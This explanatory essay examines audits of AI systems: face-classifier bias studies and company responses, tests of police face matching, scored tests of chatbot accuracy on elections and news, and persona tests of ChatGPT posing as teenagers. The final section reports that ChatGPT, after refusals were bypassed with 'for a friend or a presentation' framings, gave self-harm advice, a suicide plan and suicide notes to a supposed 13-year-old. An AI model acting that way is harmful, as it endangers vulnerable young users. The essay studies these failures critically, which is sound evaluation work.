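Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that labels the face in a photo as male or female. The photo collections normally used for such tests were badly skewed. In IJB-A, a US government collection, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament.

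A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many complexions. In the finished benchmark, 44.6% of the people were women, 46.4% had darker skin, and 21.3%, or about 270 people, were darker-skinned women.

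Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from the face matching that the ACLU tested. A wrong label means only that the software took a woman for a man or the reverse. The researchers chose labelling partly because it has only two possible answers, which makes errors easy to count, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

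In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose software is called Face++. These were the shares of each group that got the wrong label:

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
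| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a House committee that the error rate reached 47% for women with the skin types most associated with Blackness, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A skewed benchmark can hide gaps like these. If its error rate for each group stayed the same, Microsoft's software would mislabel only about 2.2% of a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, because nearly 60% of that collection are lighter-skinned men. A balanced benchmark's overall error rate doesn't describe any real customer's photos, so the rates within each group are the ones worth quoting.

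The African portraits were on average worse photographs than the European ones, which might explain the higher error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. In this group, Microsoft's software labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong, so photo quality is an unlikely explanation. Skin colour may not be the only cause, because the researchers note that the software may also have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes or hairstyles. Official portraits are well lit and show people facing the camera, so error rates on ordinary snapshots were probably higher.

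### Telling the companies before the press

Security researchers usually report a software flaw to its maker, allow time for a repair and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The Gender Shades researchers did much the same. On 19 December 2017 they sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed, and told them when it would come out. On 9 February 2018, 52 days later, the *New York Times* reported the results with the names restored. IBM had worked on a new version of its software in the meantime, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own.

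The audit deliberately named several companies. Some earlier audits had kept vendors anonymous, so the public didn't know which companies to press for a fix. Others had targeted a single company, which then faced no pressure from rivals. Because this audit listed three companies in one table, a company that did nothing could expect customers to notice when the other two improved.

Buolamwini told a House science committee that junior staff at some such companies had told her they saw signs of trouble, but that senior managers hadn't made it a priority. Other teams, she said, had never thought of checking results by skin type. One head of quality assurance regretted not testing darker-skinned faces, which would have taken more effort than the company thought necessary to sell the product. These are anecdotes from unnamed people, but they suggest why publicity might work, since companies could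 have found the problem but had little commercial reason to look for it.

### The retest

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Counted from the December notice, IBM's 66 days end on 23 February, the day before the researchers presented the first study at a conference. The retest also covered two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

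| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, far more than chance could produce with about 270 faces. Most of the improvement was in the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Some improvement would have come anyway, because software companies regularly release new versions. But it is hard to believe that all three would have reduced errors for the same neglected group within seven months of each other without public embarrassment.

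The comparison between named and unnamed companies is much weaker. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might have been falling just as quickly from a higher starting point. The researchers added Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the two were not a matched control group. Kairos had therefore been exposed to some of the publicity too. Its error rate on darker-skinned women was only 5.5 points above IBM's, a gap that could be due to chance. Kairos updated its software in October and Amazon in November, so a retest in December might have given different results for both.

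The before-and-after change is the solid part of the result, but it applies only to this benchmark. The companies didn't have the portraits between the two tests, so they couldn't simply train on them. But the portraits came from public websites, the paper explained how to collect them, and Buolamwini told the science committee that IBM and Microsoft had each built comparable data. A company that tunes its software on a near copy of a test will usually improve more on the test than on its customers' photos. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this risk and recommend testing on a separate balanced collection.

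The measured error rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, against 17.0% in the retest. IBM had counted only labels that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted the highest-scoring label whatever its confidence. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter faces but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A 99% cut-off therefore discards more photos of darker-skinned women than of any other group, and some wrong labels become missing ones. A customer would need to know both the error rate and the share of each group left without a label.

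An IBM representative described the company's contact with Buolamwini as "a very fruitful relationship" that had informed a new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The repair also had a drawback, because IBM took the photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

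### Amazon's rebuttal

Raji and Buolamwini published the retest in January 2019. Amazon, which had disputed the threshold the ACLU used six months earlier, responded within a day. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood argued that the researchers had tested the wrong task, ignored the recommended confidence level and used an outdated version of Rekognition.

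Wood was right that an error rate for labelling sex is little direct evidence of how well a system matches faces. Newspapers had not clearly separated the two. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) criticised the *New York Times* for presenting the results as a finding about police face recognition, and added that police don't use software to work out the sex of people they meet. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias and that police can use sex labels to narrow a search (summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). Neither reply shows that Rekognition's matching was biased. Her testimony to Congress made a better argument, citing a government-backed study of 11 commercial face recognition systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor.

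The complaint about confidence was weaker. The study reported results at only one setting, which is a real gap, but a high cut-off can hide failures on one group, as it probably did at IBM. ITIF argued that the researchers had overstated the problem by comparing IBM's 3.46% with 16.97% "in the initial study". The 16.97% figure came from the retest, and IBM's figure in the initial study was 34.7%. Buolamwini also pointed out that software can be wrong with high confidence, and that according to NIST research people often leave the default settings alone.

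Both sides had a point about the old version. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November, three months after the retest and two months before its publication, so the 31.4% figure may well have been out of date when newspapers printed it. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, and Amazon's post doesn't give a number. The post does report that a test of the new version on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy. With that many faces, a gap close to 31 points would have been obvious. Either the update had fixed most of the problem or Amazon's photos and settings made the test much easier. Outsiders can't tell which, because Amazon published neither the photos nor the error rates.

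Wood also wrote that AWS hadn't been able to reproduce the results. Buolamwini answered that her method had been public since 2017 and that the data was available for non-commercial use. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers signed an open letter defending the study, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. The number of signatories later passed 70. Amazon said it would welcome standard tests by NIST, but that Rekognition couldn't be downloaded and run outside Amazon's cloud. Until that changed, audits through the API were one of the few independent checks on the product.

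### Official tests of face matching

In December 2019 NIST published a study that answered much of the argument about tasks by testing face matching itself. It tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, and found a racial gap in matching as well. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photos show the same person, false match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women, the group that Gender Shades had singled out. Because results varied very widely between algorithms, the study doesn't show that errors in sex labelling predict errors in matching. It also doesn't make the headlines about Rekognition accurate.

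The most detailed recent evidence about a system that police use comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database for people in still images, such as frames from security cameras. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran some searches with the volunteer's own photo in the gallery and some without it. The ACLU's test included only searches without the person's own photo, and Clearview's included only searches with it.

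The false match columns below show how often a search for somebody missing from the gallery returned at least one person anyway:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
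| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

These results support the main finding of the early audits, that the software performs worst on darker-skinned women. They also support part of Amazon's case, since the gap in false matches disappears at a high enough threshold. At 0.90, however, the software found the right person less often when that person was Black (86.9%) than when they were white (91.3%) or Asian (97.9%). The exact ratios are less reliable than the ranking. The figures for Black women come from 60 volunteers, and there were almost no false matches for white people at 0.80, so "100 times more likely" could easily have been 30 or 300.

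The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", and the Home Office has refused to say which threshold police use. But the same summary reports that over 99% of searches at the police setting find the right person. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and those thresholds have the large gaps.

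Real searches use the national database, which has about 19 million custody photos, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery, so false matches should be more common at any given threshold. The mix of people also differs. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and white men for 69%. If the database has a similar mix, it has around six times as many photos of Black women as the test gallery and over 400 times as many of white men. As with the ACLU's arrest photos, the mix affects who has lookalikes in the gallery, so the gap between groups may be narrower in practice than in the table, with more false matches for everybody.

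The laboratory partly made this correction by adjusting the searches, but not the gallery, to match arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were then about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked false matches. The people falsely matched are the ones at risk, because a false match draws attention to somebody whose custody photo is already on file.

Wilding and Boffey revealed from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the gap but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. The public learned of the bias only in December 2025. In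 its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

This is only one case, and it involves a police service rather than a software company, but it contrasts with Gender Shades. The three companies in that study knew when the results would be published, and their fixes were still in place when the researchers checked again. The police had the same kind of evidence but no set publication date, and their fix lasted a month.

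The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the department's summary of the laboratory's test reports that some settings gave high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. However, a test with about 400 volunteers can miss real differences. Cognitec's software also had no statistically significant gap in false matches at a threshold of 0.85, although its rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. Results for two other products also depend on the settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NEC's software, which London's police use, produced significantly more false matches for Black people once the threshold dropped to 0.58. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences for Corsight's live camera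 software at the two higher of three thresholds, and omits the result for the lowest.

These laboratory tests don't cover what officers do with a match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. A year later, police inspectors found investigators who didn't know that a match was only a lead, and others who uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report, adds that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, the government promised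 new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog.

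## Scored question sets on elections and news

Chatbot answers about elections are harder to score than the face tests, in which every photo had one right answer. A reply to "Can I vote by mail?" can be right on the main point and still leave out the deadline that decides whether the ballot counts. Scoring these answers requires more judgements than the ACLU or the Gender Shades researchers had to make, and each judgement changes the headline percentage.

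Testers generally write a fixed list of questions, put them to one or more chatbots, have people who know the subject mark the answers, and publish the share that failed. In 2023 the nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot, this way. Between 21 August and 2 October, they collected its answers to questions about candidates, polls and voting in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse, which all held elections that October (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections* reports that local experts coded more than 1,000 prompts. A third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented controversies about candidates.

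A tester could defend several figures as descriptions of even this one set of answers. AlgorithmWatch's press release put the error rate at nearly 30%. Another 40% of the answers were evasive. If none of the evasive answers contained errors, about 55% of the remaining answers did (a third divided by 60%).

The 2023 figures are out of date. AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again before later state elections in Germany and found that the safeguards had improved in all of them except OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but it still advised voters not to rely on chatbots.

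### Choosing the questions

The choice of topic alone can change how bad a chatbot looks. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots mostly stayed non-partisan on political questions but gave poor answers about registration, voting and results. A test of only the procedural questions would have made them look much worse than a test of only the political ones.

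The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June 2026 test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Six models answered 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, giving 2,400 answers in all. The test covered Utah's request for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, which still count without the number if officials can verify the signature. When asked directly about the rule, the models explained this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the number in only 9 of 36 answers and explained the fallback in only 4 of those 9. Voters who don't know the rule exists will ask the broader questions, so the worse result is probably closer to their experience.

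The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in court, and they warn that the results don't estimate performance nationwide. Four of the 150 ordinary questions drew outdated or inaccurate answers at least 7 times out of 12, and those four account for about a tenth of all such answers in the test. One of them was about Pennsylvania, where a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a mail ballot. Every model gave an answer to that question in at least one language that was outdated because of the ruling. The models would have scored better on questions about states with stable rules, and worse if more of the rules had changed recently.

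NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and has come under pressure from US officials, makes its questions hard on purpose. In each round it takes false claims from the news and puts them to the leading chatbots in three ways: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the last two as "a feature, not a bug", arguing that some users have an agenda and some propagandists do use chatbots.

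That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but not to average the results. Suppose the chatbots repeated false claims for 15% of innocent questions, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign requests. The average would be 35%, but someone who just wanted to know whether a story was true would get the false version 15% of the time. The 60% rate would matter to people worried about propaganda at scale.

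The choice of claims probably matters even more. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten current false claims more than 28% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues also used leading questions, but about well-known election controversies. The models affirmed the claim in only 1% of the English answers and refuted it in 91%. The tests differ in dates, models and prompt styles, so no single cause explains the whole gap. But fact-checkers have written about the old election claims for years, and a chatbot with web access can find their articles. It will find fewer corrections for a claim that started circulating last week.

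### Deciding what counts as a failure

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They marked about 3,000 answers to common news questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to the broadcaster DW.

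The widely repeated figure was 45%, the share of answers with at least one "significant issue". The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* called these issues errors, but according to the article itself, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. ASIS International reports that the total rises to 81% when minor issues are included. The failure rate therefore ranges from 20% to 81%, depending on which problems are counted.

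Gemini also pulled up the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The BBC had run a first round on its own in February 2025, and the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the BBC's part of the second. Comparing February's 51% with the headline 45% would show less than half of that improvement.

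An even wider gap appeared in May 2026, in a test by Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbot answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Because an answer had to pass all three checks, failure rates of about 60% on each of the other two would be enough to produce the 90% if the three kinds of failure were independent. One of Forum AI's experts then wrote in the newsletter Anchor Change that people use these tools to check facts and the tools get it wrong "nearly every time", a claim the 36% error rate doesn't support.

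Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported in Time that nearly a third of the answers in de la Fuente and colleagues' test were incomplete or outdated. That is accurate, but more than half of that third consisted of answers that were correct as far as they went. In October, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, published a test of seven chatbots and search tools that separated wrong answers from those likely to cost someone a vote. In each of these tests the broad count is at least twice the narrow one:

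| Test | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | 45%, any significant issue | 20%, major accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, 2026, reported by Bloomberg Government | 90%, failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36%, factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | 29%, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12%, outdated or inaccurate |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026, voting logistics | 13.9%, outdated or inaccurate | 5.9%, could mislead a voter |

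Neither column is the correct one. A count that ignores omissions is too lenient, because an omission can keep someone from voting. A broader count should appear with its definition, but headlines rarely have room for one.

A change in how often chatbots decline to answer can also reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that, over that year, the companies gave their chatbots web access and had them answer more prompts instead of declining. But NewsGuard's "failure rate", as defined in *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), also counted non-responses. If the chatbots had declined 30% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, the failure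 rate would have fallen from 48% to 35%, while the share of false claims nearly doubled. Among the prompts that got an answer, the share of false claims would have risen from about 26% to 35%, which is still a real rise but only about half as large as the headline suggests.

### Who marks the answers

Two careful people will mark some answers differently, and raw agreement between them looks better than it is. Say each of two raters fails 29% of the answers. If they marked at random, they would still agree about 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

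$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Raters who agree on 85% of the answers in this example get a kappa of about 0.64, which is decent, but a stricter team could easily publish a different headline result.

De la Fuente and colleagues put more work into scoring than most testers. A language model first compared each answer with a reference they had compiled from official sources. Seven analysts then coded the answers by hand, and analysts independently re-read 300 of them. In their account of the method, the researchers don't report how often the two readings agreed, which a sceptical reader would want to know.

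A language model graded the answers to the leading questions. The analysts checked a 5% sample, about 30 answers, and estimated the grader's accuracy at between 92% and 100%. That is accurate enough to show that the models usually refuted false claims, but not to measure how often they affirmed one. The models affirmed a false claim in 11 of 600 answers, and a grader with an error rate of only 4% would misclassify 24.

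The EBU's raters were journalists at public broadcasters, who know the news well but work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience and were asking regulators to act. Different newsrooms marked answers in different languages, so a gap between two countries' scores could also come from one newsroom marking more strictly.

Small differences between products are just as suspect. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the 150 ordinary questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The other four products scored between 61% and 66%, too far below those two for chance to easily explain the gap.

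### Seven products before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the October test from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October, the testers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. To find out what voters ask, they copied the most common searches word for word from Google's autocomplete. This is about as close to ordinary use as an outsider can get without usage logs, though people tend to type short phrases into a search box and may explain more to a chatbot. The questions about attack lines were less neutral because they covered only attacks on Democratic candidates, but this doesn't affect the result for voting logistics.

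In a sample of October's answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of those answers. On the same assumption, those two averaged about 13% and the other five under 2%.

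An average over products treats them as equally popular, but they aren't. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that 70% to 85% of people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, and very few used Copilot or Perplexity. With those weights, the rate of wrong answers on logistics would be close to ChatGPT's 10%. However, Evertune is a vendor, and its figures cover political prompts in general, not just questions about logistics. Google's search summaries would need their own weight. De la Fuente and colleagues cite survey results in which 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, while about 10% use chatbots to get news.

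People ask these questions more often as an election approaches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app in a one-week sample published in mid-October. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% by Election Day. If all these conversations had failed as often as the logistics questions did, Claude would have given a wrong or outdated answer in about 170 of every 100,000 conversations in October and about 1,700 on Election Day. The true numbers are surely lower, because many people were asking about candidates rather than procedures, but the share rose about tenfold at the time when a wrong date could do the most harm.

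Results were worse in Spanish than in English in both detailed tests. In the October test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers, mainly because the Spanish answers left more out.

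### App or developer interface

NPR reported the October results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, so some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Meta had made a similar complaint two years earlier. In January 2024, the journalism site Proof News and the AI Democracy Projects had experts, including election officials, rate answers from five models. *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (AI Democracy Projects, 2024) presents this as a test of how models perform in their intended use, not of how easily someone can trick them. The experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Fortune (2024) reported that four of the five models wrongly indicated that Nevadans couldn't register in the final weeks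 before an election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent "Vote by Text" service for Californians.

A Meta spokesman told Quartz that the testers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", since Llama 2 was a model for developers. The testers conceded in an op-ed, reprinted by the Las Vegas Sun, that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), they also pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were running Llama 2. Meta was right that the result couldn't describe its own consumer chatbot, but it wrongly implied that ordinary people wouldn't use the model.

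The objection is strongest when the missing feature would have changed the answer, and web search is the clearest example. In the June test, only about a third of the answers without any citation, which the models probably gave from memory, were complete. A tester who uses the API with search switched off is testing a product that few voters use. Anthropic reported that in its own test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. The check is sensible, but it shows only that a search happened. De la Fuente and colleagues queried one of the same models, Sonnet 4.6, through an API with search enabled, and 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete. Nine of its answers referred to 2024 dates.

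The objection also holds when the safeguard appears beside the answer. In 2024 OpenAI pledged to direct voters to CanIVote.org, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted that no GPT-4 response in its test mentioned the site. That criticism was unfair if the link existed only in ChatGPT, which the test didn't use. Anthropic announced a pop-up directing voters to another site, TurboVote, in mid-February 2024, after the test had ended. A link or pop-up may well lead a voter to correct information, but it leaves the wrong answer on the screen, so it is a weak defence against a low accuracy score.

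A model can still do well when tested through an API, as GPT-5.5 did in June, when it had the best score of the six. But such a test puts companies at a greater disadvantage if they build more of their election safeguards into the app, which could explain part of Claude's poor results in June and October. The Washington Post's test suggests that there are other causes too. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county. Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office, and ChatGPT gave Missouri a Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. The companies behind both chatbots had by then made deals for reliable voting information.

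On balance, the nonprofit has the stronger case in the 2026 dispute. It responded to the company's objection as a tester should, by repeating the questions in the product that people use. Anthropic, the only party that can check which safeguards were running, said only that some may not have been. Asking the same questions several times on the same days through both interfaces, and publishing both error counts, would settle the dispute. Testing only the consumer product avoids it. States United's *AI and Elections* did this with ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, and found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

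### What companies and regulators did

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI had planned changes before the October test. It announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that from the autumn ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, when Americans asked about registration or polling places. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June test may not fully reflect such partnerships.

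AlgorithmWatch published the study of Bing Chat in December 2023. In March 2024 the European Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, to ask Microsoft and several other companies how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters. In May it sent Microsoft a legally binding request for documents about Bing and threatened fines if the company didn't comply. The study probably gave officials a concrete example, but the European elections that June were reason enough for them to ask. A request for information doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

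The EBU (2025) and its member broadcasters urged EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws on online services, media pluralism and reliable information. They also looked for ways to repeat the research regularly.

In October 2025, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with established online voting aids, which match users to parties by their answers to policy questions. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

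A regulator can demand internal documents that a nonprofit will never see, but its test still depends on the questions it chooses. The Dutch test was about a request that may be uncommon. In Anthropic's sample of US conversations with Claude, about 0.01% asked it whom or what to vote for. These requests were much more common for low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have little other information.

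## Testers posing as children and teenagers

To test how a chatbot treats a suicidal 13-year-old, an adult poses as the child and types the messages, because few ethics boards would let researchers put a real suicidal child in front of a product that might fail. In these persona tests, the tester also decides how old the child is, how she writes and how long she keeps going after a refusal.

### Sixty prompts and 1,200 answers

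The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes the best-known example. The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on online platforms, set up ChatGPT accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and suicidal, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad was interested in alcohol and drugs as a way to impress his friends. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and held conversations of up to two hours. By the Center's timings, ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within 2 minutes and produced a suicide plan within 65 minutes. The researchers easily got around refusals by claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation.

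The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the chats. In *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported that the chatbot typically warned against risky behaviour and often shared a crisis hotline, but then supplied detailed, personalised plans. The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told them he had cried over the suicide notes that ChatGPT wrote, addressed to a girl's parents, siblings and friends. These chats are an evocative audit in Buolamwini's sense, and they show that the failure can happen.

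In a separate test, researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) reports that 638 of the 1,200 responses were harmful, which gave the headline figure of 53%.

The number 1,200 makes this look more precise than it is. If ChatGPT gives a harmful answer to one prompt, it will probably do so again when a researcher resends the same prompt, so the second answer adds little information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview 20 people in each of 60 villages, and they correct for it by working out how many independent responses the sample is worth:

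$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of responses (1,200) and m is the number per prompt (20). The correlation ρ measures how alike the responses to the same prompt are. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the chance of failure, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

| ρ | Equivalent independent responses | Margin of error around 53% |
|---|---|---|
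| 0 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.25 | 209 | ±6.8 points |
| 0.5 | 114 | ±9.1 points |
| 1 | 60 | ±12.6 points |

ρ can't be calculated from the total, but a value of 0.5 or more would be unsurprising for prompts that range from mild to extreme. Even the widest margin accounts only for random sampling error. It is calculated as if the 60 prompts were a random sample of what troubled teenagers type, but the researchers chose them to cover some of the worst harms.

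The total is also consistent with two very different products. If 32 of the 60 prompts had failed every time and the other 28 had never failed, the count would have been 640, close to the Center's total, and a teenager who asked any of those 28 would have received no harmful answers. If every prompt had failed 53% of the time, a teenager who asked any of the questions three times would have had about a 90% chance of at least one harmful answer. A count of failures for each prompt would distinguish these cases.

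The Center's figure also depends on how strictly it scored the answers. Neither its announcement nor the report's key findings give a rule for scoring a response as harmful, beyond examples such as dangerous advice about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Many of the answers that O'Brien and Ortutay read included a warning or a hotline number alongside the dangerous detail. Failing such answers seems right when the user is 13, because a hotline number doesn't make an hour-by-hour plan for mixing alcohol and drugs safe. But a scorer who gave credit for the warnings would have arrived at a lower figure.

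Elections testers have argued with companies over API testing, which has a further drawback here because API requests don't come from an account with a date of birth. The 53% figure therefore can't show whether ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds differently from adults. The recorded chats are better evidence of that. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that ChatGPT appeared to ignore both the birth date on an account and a prompt that began "I'm 50kg and a boy".

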